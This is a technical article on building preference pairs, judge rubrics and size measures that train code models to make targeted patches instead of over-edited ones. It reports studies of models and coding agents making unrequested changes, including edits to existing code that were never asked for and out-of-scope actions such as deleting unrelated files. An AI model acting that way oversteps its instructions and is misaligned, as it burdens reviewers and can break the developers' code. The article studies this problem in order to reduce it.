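# Preference Data and Model-Judge Rubrics That Favor Targeted Code Patches

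## The problem, and the two training signals

Software developers now hand much of their routine editing to large language models. A developer describes a bug or a small feature, and the model reads the existing code and returns a patch (also called a diff), which is the set of lines to add and remove. Many of these patches work but change far more code than the request requires. Researchers call such unneeded changes over-editing. A targeted patch makes all the changes that the request asks for or makes necessary, and no others.

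The extra changes take time to review. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-source projects in which reviewers rejected large patches less for their size than for the risk of unnecessary changes. Two kinds of training signal can push a model toward the targeted patch: comparisons that rank a narrow fix above a sweeping rewrite, and scores from a second language model that acts as a judge.

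### One bug, two patches

Take a Python function that adds up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(x):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(x) - 1):
        s += x[i]
    return s
```

Its only bug is the expression `range(len(x) - 1)`, which stops one element early, so that `total([1, 2, 3])` returns 3 instead of 6. The correct expression is `range(len(x))`. Patch A changes that expression and leaves the other four lines alone. Patch B corrects it too, but also adds input checks, renames the variables and restructures the function:

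```python
def total(x):
    if x is None:
        raise ValueError("x must not be None")
    if len(x) == 0:
        return 0
    result = 0
    for index in range(len(x)):
        value = x[index]
        result = result + value
    return result
```

Suppose the project has two tests, one expecting 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` and one expecting 0 for an empty list. Both patches pass both tests. A test suite only compares the program's outputs with the expected ones, so its result doesn't measure how much code a patch changed. If a developer trains a model by rewarding every patch that passes, A and B get the same reward, and the training doesn't teach the model to prefer A.

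Patch B also behaves differently from patch A when the function receives `None` instead of a list. With patch A, the function still raises the original `TypeError`, but with patch B it raises a `ValueError`, so a caller that catches only `TypeError` will now crash. The check for an empty list has no effect, because the loop already returns 0 in that case. A reviewer has to work out which addition changes the function's behavior.

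Patches like B appear in real models' output. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave several models a function with a one-line off-by-one bug and five tests. Changing that line is enough to pass all five. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version also passed all the tests. The researchers ran the same input through 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of lines inserted ranged from 2 to 60 depending on the model, which suggests that the excess comes more from the model than from the task.

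### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to one request, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. For the function above, A would be the chosen response and B the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler way to train on examples, trains the model to reproduce an example answer such as A, but never shows it an answer like B labeled as worse.

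The usual way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, applied a variant of DPO to program repair in order to get smaller changes. Without the penalty term that they added, their objective is the plain DPO loss:

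$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid q)}\right)\right]
$$

Here *q* is the request together with the code to repair, *y*⁺ is the chosen patch, and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟, the collection of pairs. *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *q*) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to patch *y* given *q*, and *P*<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability under the frozen copy. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant β controls how far the trained model drifts from the frozen one.

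At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss for the pair is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of A and halves the probability of B, the loss falls to about 0.63.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it also falls when both patches become less likely, as long as B's logarithm falls more than A's. The penalty that Dai and colleagues added guards against this by raising the loss whenever the chosen patch becomes less likely than under the frozen model.

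The formula contains no term for patch size. A model trained this way can learn any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected patches, so whether it learns to edit narrowly depends on how the developer builds the pairs.

### A model judge, with or without a rubric

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In the single-patch form, the judge receives a request and one patch and returns a number or a verdict. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 this way to screen 11,821 patches written by human developers, and it passed 4,109, about 35%, as minimal and free of certain common kinds of padding. In the comparative form, the judge receives two patches for the same request and names the better one.

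Developers can use a judge's score as a reward in training. They can also use it without changing the model's weights, by sampling n candidate patches and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection). The two signals overlap, because a judge's verdict that patch A is better than patch B is also a preference pair.

Without further instructions, the result depends on what the judge model treats as good code. B's check for `None` may then count as careful rather than intrusive, and judges may favor length and thoroughness in general. A rubric reduces this dependence by giving the judge a list of separate, usually weighted, criteria to mark one by one. A rubric for the running example might give three points if the loop reaches the last element, one point if an empty list still returns 0, and two points if the patch contains no unrequested change, meaning an edit that the request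 neither asks for nor makes necessary. This last kind of criterion is called a scope item. A judge that marks correctly gives A six points out of six and B four. Without the scope item, both patches would get full marks, the same tie that the tests produced.

### Measuring the size of a patch

Anyone who wants to check whether either signal works needs a way to measure patches. Four measures recur in the research.

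*Changed lines* is the number of lines a patch adds plus the number it deletes, so an altered line counts twice. Patch A deletes one line and adds one, for a total of 2. Patch B keeps only the `def` line, deletes the other four and adds nine, for a total of 13. Some studies also report net changes, which is additions minus deletions. The net change is 0 for A and 5 for B.

*Edited files* is the number of files that a patch modifies. It matters in large projects, but it doesn't distinguish A from B, since each modifies one file.

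*Code consistency rate* is the share of code lines that a fix preserves. *PAFT*'s version (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the share of lines in the repaired code that also appear word for word in the buggy code, after removing comments and standardizing the spacing. Patch A scores 4/5, or 0.80, and Patch B scores 1/10, or 0.10. Even a perfect one-line fix cannot score high in a function this short, so the rate is more useful for comparing two fixes of the same code than fixes across different functions.

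*Token-level edit distance* counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one piece of code into another, where the unit is a token: a name, a number, an operator or a punctuation mark. Patch A deletes two tokens, the minus sign and the 1. Zhu and colleagues divide the count by the number of tokens in the longer of the two function bodies and call the result *d*. They then subtract what the repair had to cost anyway:

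$$
E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)
$$

*C* is the buggy code, *M* the model's repair and *G* the known minimal repair. A repair identical to *G* has an excess *E* of exactly zero, and a positive value means the model changed more than it had to. The researchers knew *G* because they planted the bugs themselves, in 400 Python functions. With both models at high reasoning, GPT-5.5 produced passing repairs on 82.3% of those tasks with an average excess of 0.299, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.2% with an average excess of 0.075. The pass rates alone would not have shown this fourfold difference in excess editing.

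These measures differ in how well they match programmers' judgments. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs with the model names hidden. When a majority agreed on which patch was easier to review, they chose the one with the smaller excess in 94.8% of cases. But a large excess did not always mean over-editing. In an audit of 100 high-excess repairs, the annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide on 4.

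Counting changed lines did worse in a study by Yang and colleagues, who asked three annotators to choose between passing patches for 50 real Java bugs. In a round limited to cases where the measures disagreed, changed-line counts agreed with the annotators at close to chance level (Cohen's kappa between −0.14 and 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Character-level edit distance scored between 0.68 and 0.84, and the code consistency rate between 0.52 and 0.68. Line counts are crude partly because renaming one variable that occurs on ten lines counts as 20 changed lines. They are still the standard measure for whole repositories, and the largest survey of the problem uses them.

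### How common the excess is

Luo and colleagues collected the patches of 28 repair systems from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified in November 2025. This benchmark contains 500 real issues from Python projects, each with tests and the developer's own fix, called the reference patch. For each issue a system resolved, the researchers divided the size of the system's patch by the size of the reference patch, then averaged these ratios for each system. On this scale, if A were the reference patch, B would score +550%.

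The median system changed 121.78% more lines than the developers had. Its net changes were 80.91% higher, and it edited 13.06% more files. Cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, was 43.99% higher. Each added branch raises it by one, so B's two `if` statements would add two. All 28 systems exceeded the developers in total changed lines, by between 17.62% (Agentless) and 15,143% (a system built on the model GLM 4.6). Three systems had lower net changes than the developers, five edited fewer files, and six had lower complexity. A reference patch may not be the smallest possible, so these figures measure distance from what developers did rather than from a true minimum.

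The most extreme figures overstate how much the systems change the program itself, because some systems leave new tests, or scripts that reproduce the bug, in the final patch. These additions explain the extreme figures much better than those in the middle of the table. The researchers checked for them by hand and found them in at least 79% of the resolved issues for each of the four systems above +1,000%, and in 320 of 341 for the GLM 4.6 system. But the median system had them in only 7 issues, and Trae and Lingxi, two high-ranking systems with none, still changed 98% and 82% more lines than the developers.

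The survey also found that systems that revise a candidate patch repeatedly before submitting it averaged +406% in changed lines, against +96% for those that do not. The twelve systems that resolved the most issues averaged +223%, and the twelve that resolved the fewest averaged +118%. Both differences are statistically significant, but the groups overlap considerably. If one patch were drawn at random from the systems with repeated revision and one from those without, the first would be larger only about 60% of the time, ties aside. Luo and colleagues treat these links as associations. The designs were not randomly assigned, and systems that revise repeatedly may differ in other ways, including the underlying model.

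The same caution applies to their finding on prompts, where systems that explicitly instruct the model to keep changes minimal averaged +209% and systems with no such instruction averaged +191%. Such an instruction does help, at least on short functions with planted bugs. Zhu and colleagues tested this on their 400 functions by adding one clause to the request ("but keep as much of the original code as possible") and changing nothing else. Across 50 combinations of model and setting, the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points and the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, which left about two thirds of the excess in place.

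A later study of newer models, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), examined 6,728 successful patches that 18 models produced on SWE-bench Verified, all running in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the earlier survey's figure, but the ratio fell to 1.09 without test files and to 0.86 when documentation and comments were also excluded. Models that resolved more issues did not leave more unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified, but they did on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, where most of the extra edits were code rather than tests.

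A patch's size does not show whether its code has a purpose, so Goel and colleagues undid each block of changed code separately and reran the benchmark's tests. By this check, the models' code on SWE-bench Verified was slightly more necessary than the developers', with an average of 88.7% of the blocks in a patch needed, against 86.4%. The researchers then also counted a block as needed if undoing it altered the program's behavior in a way that the developer's patch shared. This put the developers ahead, at 97.0% against 92.5% for the models. Among the blocks that could be undone without failing the tests, 89% of those the researchers could probe changed what the program did on some input, as B's check for `None` does. The rest were closer to B's redundant check for an empty list.

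## Deciding which changes count as unrequested

A preference label and a scope item both depend on a decision about what the request covers. That decision was easy for the function `total`, because the request was to stop the loop from missing the last element, and patch B's input checks and new variable names had nothing to do with that. But many real requests require edits that the developer never mentions. If labelers treat every unmentioned edit as excess, the model learns to leave work unfinished.

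### Four kinds of edit

A workable rule sorts each edit by its relation to the request. The table applies it to two requests about `total`.

| Kind of edit | "Fix `total`, which leaves out the last number" | "Move `total` into `pricing.py`" |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the request | Correct the range of the loop | Delete the function from the old file and add it to the new one |
| Made necessary by the request | Add a test that expects 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` | Update the import in every file that uses `total` |
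| Related but optional | Raise a clearer error for `None` | Replace the loop with Python's built-in `sum` |
| Unrelated | Reformat another function in the same file | Rename a variable elsewhere in `pricing.py` |

Edits in the first two rows belong in a targeted patch, and those in the last two count as unrequested. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* for Claude Opus 4.5 makes the same distinction by limiting changes to those "directly requested or clearly necessary".

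A requested change often requires edits in other files. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built 1,161 tasks in which a coding agent has to move a function to another file and update the imports in files that depend on it. A program then compares the result with a reference solution. It penalizes the agent for rewriting the function during the move, but not for import updates that match the reference. On file-management tasks, which include these moves, GPT-5 running in the open-source agent OpenHands made unintended changes to existing code or its documentation in 38% of cases.

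Whether a new test is necessary depends partly on the project's customs. Goel and colleagues did not grade test edits as needed or unneeded, because SWE-bench resets the test files before grading a patch, so these edits can't affect the result. They did check whether the tests were useful, by planting 1,962 small bugs in patched code. The tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of these bugs, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%. It is reasonable to count a test of the fix as necessary wherever the project expects one, and a test of something else as optional.

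Optional edits cause the most trouble because they are often sensible. Yang and colleagues describe a bug from Defects4J, a benchmark of real Java bugs, in which a loop used `break` where it needed `continue`. One model corrected this and added a check for null or empty strings. Its patch passed the tests, but the loop didn't need the check, and a reviewer would have to work out why it was there.

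### Undoing an edit to see whether it was necessary

The obvious way to identify a necessary edit is to undo it and see whether anything required stops working. Goel and colleagues automated this with the benchmark's tests. Their example is a hypothetical patch for a report that `parse_date("")` raises an error instead of returning `None`. The patch has four separate blocks: a type check, the fix, a renamed variable and a line of debug logging. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so one block in four is necessary.

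But tests miss some required behavior. Of the 3,559 blocks that the researchers could probe and that weren't needed to pass the tests, 35.5% produced behavior that the developer's fix also produced, so a labeler who relied on the tests alone would probably have mislabeled them. Another 44.6% changed behavior that the developer's fix left unchanged.

The method also tests each block as a whole. Patch B changed every line of `total` after the first, so its changes form a single block. Undoing that block brings the bug back, so by this test patch B contains nothing unnecessary. A labeler has to separate the edits inside such a block before judging them.

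Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required, over-editing or unsure, but people have not labeled them yet. Two model judges gave matching labels for 72 of the 80.

### A root-cause fix that is larger than the symptom fix

Suppose two other functions call the original, buggy `total`:

```python
def invoice(prices):
    return total(prices)

def receipt(prices):
    return total(prices) + prices[-1]
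```

Whoever wrote `receipt` noticed that the last price was missing and added it back. A user now reports that `invoice([1, 2, 3])` returns 3 instead of 6. The symptom fix copies the workaround into `invoice` and changes two lines. The root-cause fix corrects the loop in `total`, removes the workaround from `receipt`, and changes four lines. The user didn't mention `receipt`, but without that edit `receipt([1, 2, 3])` would start returning 9.

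The larger patch should be labeled chosen. Both patches return 6 for the reported list, but the symptom fix leaves `total` wrong for every other caller. It also crashes `invoice([])`, which used to return 0. Rewarding the symptom fix for being smaller would teach the model to hide bugs.

The answer can change if the request limits the fix, for instance because another team owns `total` and the developer wants a temporary correction in `invoice`. Then a patch confined to `invoice` should be the chosen response, provided it handles the empty list. Fixing the root cause also does not justify rewriting `total` the way patch B does. A good pair to teach this has the four-line fix as the chosen response and the same fix plus the rewrite as the rejected one.

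Passing the tests is not enough to decide such cases. Wang and colleagues, cited by Goel and colleagues, found that many passing patches behave differently from the developer's fix on inputs the tests don't cover.

### One bug in several places

Suppose `average` and `highest` contain the same faulty loop as `total`, and a monthly report calls all three. If the request is "the monthly report ignores the last day", the patch that corrects all three functions should be chosen over one that corrects only `total`, which has no unnecessary edits but leaves the report wrong.

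If the request is "`total` ignores the last element", labelers should choose the response that makes the one-line fix and ideally also tells the developer about the other two functions. Correcting those without asking would change results the developer didn't mention, and their callers may contain workarounds like the one in `receipt`. Some teams would still want all three corrected at once, which is also defensible, but their labelers then have to apply that policy to every pair, or the model will receive contradictory examples.

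### A request such as "clean this up"

A vague request names no particular edit, so the labeler has to decide which edits it covers. For the corrected version of `total`, "clean this up" most plausibly covers changes to how the function is written, but not to what it does. Replacing the body with `return sum(x)` changes five lines and gives the same result for lists of numbers. The labeler should prefer that patch to one that only adds a one-line description, which is smaller but leaves the clumsy loop in place. The labeler should also prefer it to a patch that adds a new `ValueError` or tidies the neighboring functions, because the developer pointed to one function and did not ask for new behavior.

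Sometimes even the word "this" is unclear, and two careful labelers will pick different patches. It is then better to drop the pair or make the request more specific than to force a label. But if every request in the dataset spells out its limits, a model may never have to infer them. An experiment on a related problem suggests that this is a weakness. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code matched tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorized to do. Removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, though these were actions such as deleting unrelated files rather than oversized patches.

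### Counting missed edits as well as extra ones

A patch can do too little or too much, so a single measure of size can't score it properly. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, score the two errors separately. They had language models plant bugs in working programs, kept the bugs that made tests fail, and combined up to four in one program. Because they know the correct fix for each bug, they can calculate

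$$
\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i\,|E_i|, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i
$$

Here *k* is the number of planted bugs, |*E*<sub>i</sub>| is the number of line edits in the known fix for bug *i*, and |*Ê*| is the number of line edits the model made. An altered line counts as one edit. To find *F*<sub>i</sub>, the researchers apply the model's edit for bug *i* together with the known fixes for all the other bugs. *F*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the resulting program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. This makes precision a share of edits and recall a share of bugs.

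The monthly report has three one-line bugs, so a patch that corrects only `total` has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. A patch that corrects all three functions scores 1 on both. If it also changes nine other lines, its recall stays at 1 but its precision falls to 3/12, or 0.25.

If applied strictly, the formula would penalize a correct fix that needs three lines where the known fix has one. The researchers therefore allow two extra lines per bug in their set of 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, and one per bug in a set of 484 programs with multi-line bugs. A line counts toward this allowance only if the fix needs it to pass the tests, so unnecessary lines still lower the score.

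On the multi-line set, GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% vs. 75.8%) and had almost the same recall (83.0% vs. 83.4%), but its precision was lower (60.9% vs. 77.8%). Programmers with more than five years of Python experience also rated how targeted the patches were on a scale of 1 to 5, and their ratings tracked precision fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.72).

Chai and colleagues then read 240 of the imperfect patches. Among those that failed the tests despite some correct edits, 31.4% had fixed some of the bugs cleanly and missed others, while 39.2% had fixed every planted bug and broken something else. The scoring sometimes penalized correct edits. In patches that passed the tests with full recall but imperfect precision, 1.9% of the extra edits fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed. In 70% of the passing patches with imperfect recall,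 the scoring program had failed to recognize a correct repair.

### Listing the expected edits in advance

An ordinary maintenance request has no planted bugs, so somebody has to write down which parts of the codebase the change should touch. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in a pilot study of 40 tasks from one company's codebase. For each task, a separate agent wrote a boundary contract, which marks files and other artifacts as editable, inspect-only, required or protected. For example, a test file might be required even though the request doesn't mention it, and an interface might be inspect-only because it is useful to read but wrong to change.

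The researchers ran the same coding agent once with and once without the contract. They compared its edits with an answer key that the agent never saw, counting expected edits that it made or omitted, extra edits, and edits to protected artifacts. Precision is the share of the agent's edits that were expected, and recall is the share of expected edits that it made.

| | Without contract | With contract |
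|---|---|---|
| Expected edits made | 46 | 74 |
| Expected edits omitted | 62 | 34 |
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Patches that met every requirement | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Eun and colleagues published the numbers of omitted and extra edits, along with a combined score (F1) of 0.438 without the contract and 0.726 with it. The number of edits made, the precision and the recall can be calculated from those figures. Eun and colleagues did not publish the number of protected edits.

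The contract reduced both errors at once, which a plain instruction to change less probably would not do. Part of the gain may come from telling the agent where to look, but extra edits still fell from 29 to 9 on the 21 tasks where both runs edited at least one of the same files. The evidence is also thin because each task ran only once per condition and the reviewers read the patches without running the full test suite.

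The counts also treat each artifact as a single unit. If the file containing `total` is on the list, patch B counts as one expected edit, just as patch A does. A list can also be too narrow, and some runs failed for that reason. Eun and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask to extend the boundary, or extend it without asking and record why. Labelers need a similar option, or they will mark the edit to `receipt` as extra whenever nobody anticipated it.

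### Which measure of size matches reviewers' choices

Labelers who have two passing patches and no list of expected edits may fall back on size. Yang and colleagues tested how well each measure matches a reviewer's choice between two passing patches, and changed-line counts did poorly. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science compared patches for 50 bugs chosen at random from Defects4J. The researchers hid the model names, shuffled the order of the patches and did not allow ties. They told the annotators to prefer the patch that best preserved the original intent and avoided unnecessary modifications. The annotators agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

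The first round used randomly sampled pairs, and the second used pairs on which the measures disagreed. The table gives each measure's lowest and highest agreement (Cohen's kappa) with an individual annotator.

| Measure | Random pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level edit distance | 0.65 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Code consistency rate | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Changed lines | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
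| Changed tokens | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Code consistency rate did slightly better than edit distance on random pairs, but edit distance did better on pairs where the measures conflicted. Each measure had its own selection of conflicting pairs, so the figures for those pairs don't all describe the same patches.

Because the instructions already favored fewer modifications, the study can't show that reviewers prefer small patches in general. It shows which measure best matches that preference when both patches pass the tests. Edit distance would still favor the wrong patch in the invoice example, since the symptom fix changes 13 characters and the root-cause fix changes 17. Labelers should first rule out any patch that doesn't complete the task, and use edit distance only to choose among the rest.

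## Building pairs in which the narrow fix wins

To train on preferences, a developer needs two versions of the same fix, one narrow and one sweeping, for hundreds or thousands of requests. Programmers rarely fix the same bug twice, so researchers have to find or produce the missing version. They have sampled a model several times, matched a programmer's failed submission with a later one that passed, split mixed commits, and had a model add unnecessary changes to good patches. Some of the results are preference pairs, while others are SFT examples in which the sweeping version appears only in the input or not at all.

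### Sampling several fixes from one model

The simplest method needs a model, some buggy programs and their tests. Zhu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. They took 4,141 programs from DeepCoder, a public set of coding problems, planted between one and ten bugs in each, and kept only programs that failed their tests. The model wrote eight candidate repairs per program, about 33,000 in all. They discarded the candidates that failed the tests and ranked the rest by edit distance from the known repair. For each program, they used the closest candidate as the chosen response and the farthest as the rejected one.

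Suppose three of the eight candidates for `total` fail, three are copies of patch A, one replaces the body with `return sum(x)`, and one is patch B. The recipe then pairs A with B and leaves out the rest.

The researchers also built an SFT set from the same candidates, using the three closest passing repairs as example answers. Another SFT set uses the known repairs. Neither set contains a rejected response.

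Ranking candidates by distance from the known repair is almost the same as ranking them by patch size. Let *D* be the number of token edits between two programs, *C* the buggy code, *G* the known repair and *M* a candidate. The triangle inequality gives

$$
|D(M, C) - D(M, G)| \le D(G, C)
$$

For `total`, the known repair takes two token edits, so the two measures differ by at most two for any candidate. The gap can be wider in a program with ten planted bugs. The ranking also penalizes a valid fix that differs from the known repair. In the audit of 100 high-excess repairs, 17 were such fixes, so some of the rejected patches here probably are too.

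A program yields a usable pair only if at least two candidates pass and their edits differ in size, so programs that the model rarely repairs drop out. If the model already edits narrowly, its largest passing edit may be only slightly larger than its smallest, and Zhu and colleagues don't describe a minimum gap between the two.

### Successive submissions by one programmer

People who enter programming contests often submit a program that fails, correct it and submit it again. Dai and colleagues used such histories from CodeNet, an archive of contest submissions, to build a dataset called ACPR (Accuracy-Consistency Program Repair). For each failed Python program, they looked for a passing one that the same person submitted later for the same problem.

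A later submission may be a new program rather than a correction, so the researchers filtered the matches. They removed comments and compared the two programs with BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They kept matches that scored above 0.6. If a programmer had several, they kept only the most similar one. They also added tests, since CodeNet has only about four per problem, and dropped submissions whose results under these tests differed from the contest's verdict.

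This left more than 52,000 triplets, each with a buggy program, a test that it fails and the programmer's own corrected version. The triplets are SFT data, because each contains only one working program. Fixes that required restructuring the program would often fall below the similarity filter's threshold of 0.6, so the data underrepresent bugs that need a large change.

Dai and colleagues' repair system, AdaPatcher, has one model that marks suspicious lines and another, the Program Modifier, that writes the fix. They built the preference pairs after training the Program Modifier on the triplets. They had it generate fixes, ran the tests, and paired a fix that preserved more of the original code with one that preserved less. The selection rule in the project's code repository (zhenlongDai, *AdaPatcher*) is to take the outputs with the highest and lowest code consistency rates and keep the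 pair if the rates differ by more than 0.1. In a 28-line program, the average length in the training set, that is about three lines. Patches A and B, at 0.80 and 0.10, would easily clear the threshold.

### Separating a fix from a mixed commit

A single commit often mixes a bug fix with unrelated maintenance. If somebody has already separated the two, the mixed commit can be the sweeping version in the pair and the fix alone can be the narrow one.

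Luo and colleagues took this approach for part of the training data of RECAP, a model that rewrites a finished patch as a smaller one. They used an existing dataset in which researchers had combined 350 single-purpose commits into 1,400 tangled ones. Each original commit has a label such as "fix", "refactor" or "build". Luo and colleagues kept the 533 tangled commits that had the "fix" label and at least one other. RECAP is trained to output the fix alone, given the tangled commit and the message of the original fix. These are SFT examples too, but they convert easily into preference pairs in which the commit message is the request, the fix is the chosen response and the tangled commit is the rejected one.

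For `total`, a tangled commit might correct the range, reformat `average` and update a build script. Both versions contain the same correction, so they differ only in the additional work, which real developers wrote. But that work is self-contained and separate from the fix, while Patch B's rewrite changes the same lines as the fix. A model trained only on tangled commits would get little practice with unnecessary changes that are mixed into the fix.

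### Padding a concise patch

Luo and colleagues built most of RECAP's training data by having a model enlarge concise patches. They began with about 19,000 issues from the training portion of SWE-bench. Removing empty or malformed patches and any that would not fit in a 32,000-token prompt left 11,821 developer patches. GPT-5.2 screened these for conciseness, and 4,109 passed. The researchers randomly drew half of those, 2,054 patches, while preserving the mix of projects and patch sizes. They assigned 1,643 to SFT and 411 to preference training.

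GPT-5.2 produced two sweeping versions of each fix. For the first, it rewrote the developer's patch as a larger one that was supposed to preserve the fix, following a list of seven kinds of inflation. For the second, it wrote ten extensive patches from scratch, using only the issue and the relevant code, and the researchers kept the largest. The table lists the seven kinds of inflation, with added examples for `total` and `invoice`.

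| Category | Typical patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly complex solutions | Elaborate logic where a simple condition would do; a new framework for a small fix | Turn `total` into a class |
| Unnecessary or irrelevant changes | Edits to unrelated code or extra files; needless helpers | Add a helper that returns the last index |
| Code overwrite | Rewriting whole functions; duplicating behavior that exists elsewhere | Replace the whole body, as patch B does |
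| Overfitting fixes | Case-by-case checks; correcting callers instead of the cause | Add the last price in `invoice` and leave `total` wrong |
| Documentation and comments | Docstrings or comments about the fix or the code around it | Add a comment on the off-by-one error |
| Reinventing or bypassing abstractions | Rewriting what a built-in option or existing helper already does | Write a new loop in `invoice` instead of calling `total` |
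| Formatting and cosmetic noise | Blank lines, renaming, reordered imports, redundant `else` blocks | Rename `s` to `result` |

Overfitting fixes sit awkwardly on this list because they can be smaller than the right fix, as the symptom fix for `invoice` was.

Luo and colleagues based the categories on earlier studies of oversized patches, and the mix may not match what models add on their own. Zhu and colleagues took 530 passing repairs by leading models, each with a large excess, and had GPT-5.5 label them. It found broad validation, checks or fallbacks in 64.2% of the repairs and rewritten data flow in 63.2%. Another 34.7% changed outputs or side effects, 23.6% added features such as plots, and 3.2% added backup resources. The percentages overlap because one repair can have several labels. Defensive checks are thus the most common kind of real excess, but RECAP's list mentions them only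 under overfitting. The patches GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch may partly make up for this, since it did not have to follow the list.

A model trained only on padded patches may learn to cut every patch it receives. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues turned 20% of the SWE-bench SFT patches (328) into "as-is" examples, in which the developer's concise patch is both the input and the target. The other 1,315 patches each supply two examples, one per sweeping version, which brings the full set to 2,958 examples.

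The preference pairs use the remaining 411 patches, which again have two sweeping versions each, giving 822 inputs. After the SFT stage, the researchers had the resulting model write ten shortened versions of each input. For each input, they used the developer's patch as the chosen response and a version larger than that patch as the rejected one, which gave 822 pairs.

| Source | Patch the model receives | Target or chosen patch | Rejected patch | Type | Examples |
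|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPR | Fix that preserves less code | Fix that preserves more code | None | SFT | 1,227 |
| Tangled commits | Mixed commit | Fix alone | None | SFT | 533 |
| SWE-bench | Sweeping version, or the concise patch for as-is examples | Developer's patch | None | SFT | 2,958 |
| SWE-bench | Sweeping version | Developer's patch | Larger output of the SFT model | Preference | 822 |

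Only 15% of the 5,540 examples are preference pairs. The ACPR examples began as preference pairs, but Luo and colleagues moved the sweeping fix into the input and used them for SFT.

All of RECAP's data train a model to shorten a patch it receives. Someone who wants a model to write a narrow patch in the first place could remove the sweeping version from the input and label it rejected. They would have to test the sweeping versions first, because GPT-5.2 may have broken the fix while padding it. A broken fix matters less for RECAP, where the target is still the developer's patch, but in a preference pair it would change what the model learns from the label.

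### When the rejected patch is also wrong

A patch for `total` might rename every variable and still stop one element early. Ranking patch A above it is correct, but a model can reduce its training loss on that pair by learning to prefer either code that works or small changes. This ambiguity is the main confound in preference data for narrow edits.

A good score on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem. Suppose 800 of 1,000 rejected patches are broken. A model that has learned only to prefer working code ranks those 800 pairs correctly and gets about half of the other 200 right by chance, so it scores about 90% without any preference for narrow edits.

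The published descriptions of the ACPR preference pairs disagree on whether the rejected code is correct. Dai and colleagues define the preferred code as the correct version with fewer modifications and the other as "the incorrect version with more extensive modifications", and they kept this wording in the version published at the AAAI conference. Luo and colleagues, who reused 1,227 of the pairs, describe each as two correct solutions whose consistency rates differ by at least 0.1. The selection rule in zhenlongDai's repository fits either description because it is stated only in terms of the difference in consistency.

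"Incorrect" may have been a loose word for "dispreferred". AdaPatcher's repair accuracy did not rise after this stage of training, which is weak evidence that both versions already worked. Running the tests on both patches in each pair would settle this. Until somebody does, it is safer not to cite ACPR as a dataset that isolates edit size.

RECAP's 822 preference pairs have a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues selected the rejected patches by size and do not describe testing whether they work. They attribute the benefit of these pairs to a contrast with the model's "over-aggressive samples", meaning patches that cut too much, yet every rejected patch is larger than the developer's. A patch can both cut too much and be larger if it drops a necessary line but keeps enough unnecessary code, and such a patch is broken. Preference training increased the number of issues that RECAP's output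 resolved, which would make sense if many of the rejected patches were broken.

Zhu and colleagues avoid most of the problem by requiring both patches to pass the tests. But a third of the large repairs they labeled passed despite changing outputs or side effects. Patch B is a mild case, since it raises a different error for `None`. A stricter check runs both patches on many generated inputs and compares the results. If the results differ, the pair can still be useful, but it teaches the model to avoid unrequested changes in behavior and should be labeled accordingly.

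*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite design for code generation. GPT-4o wrote programs and tests, then repaired each failing program up to five times. The version that finally passed became the chosen response, and a randomly selected earlier version became the rejected one. These pairs are meant to teach correctness, so the rejected version is deliberately wrong, and the correct version is often longer. They would be poor data for teaching a model about edit size.

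### Comments, style and other shortcuts

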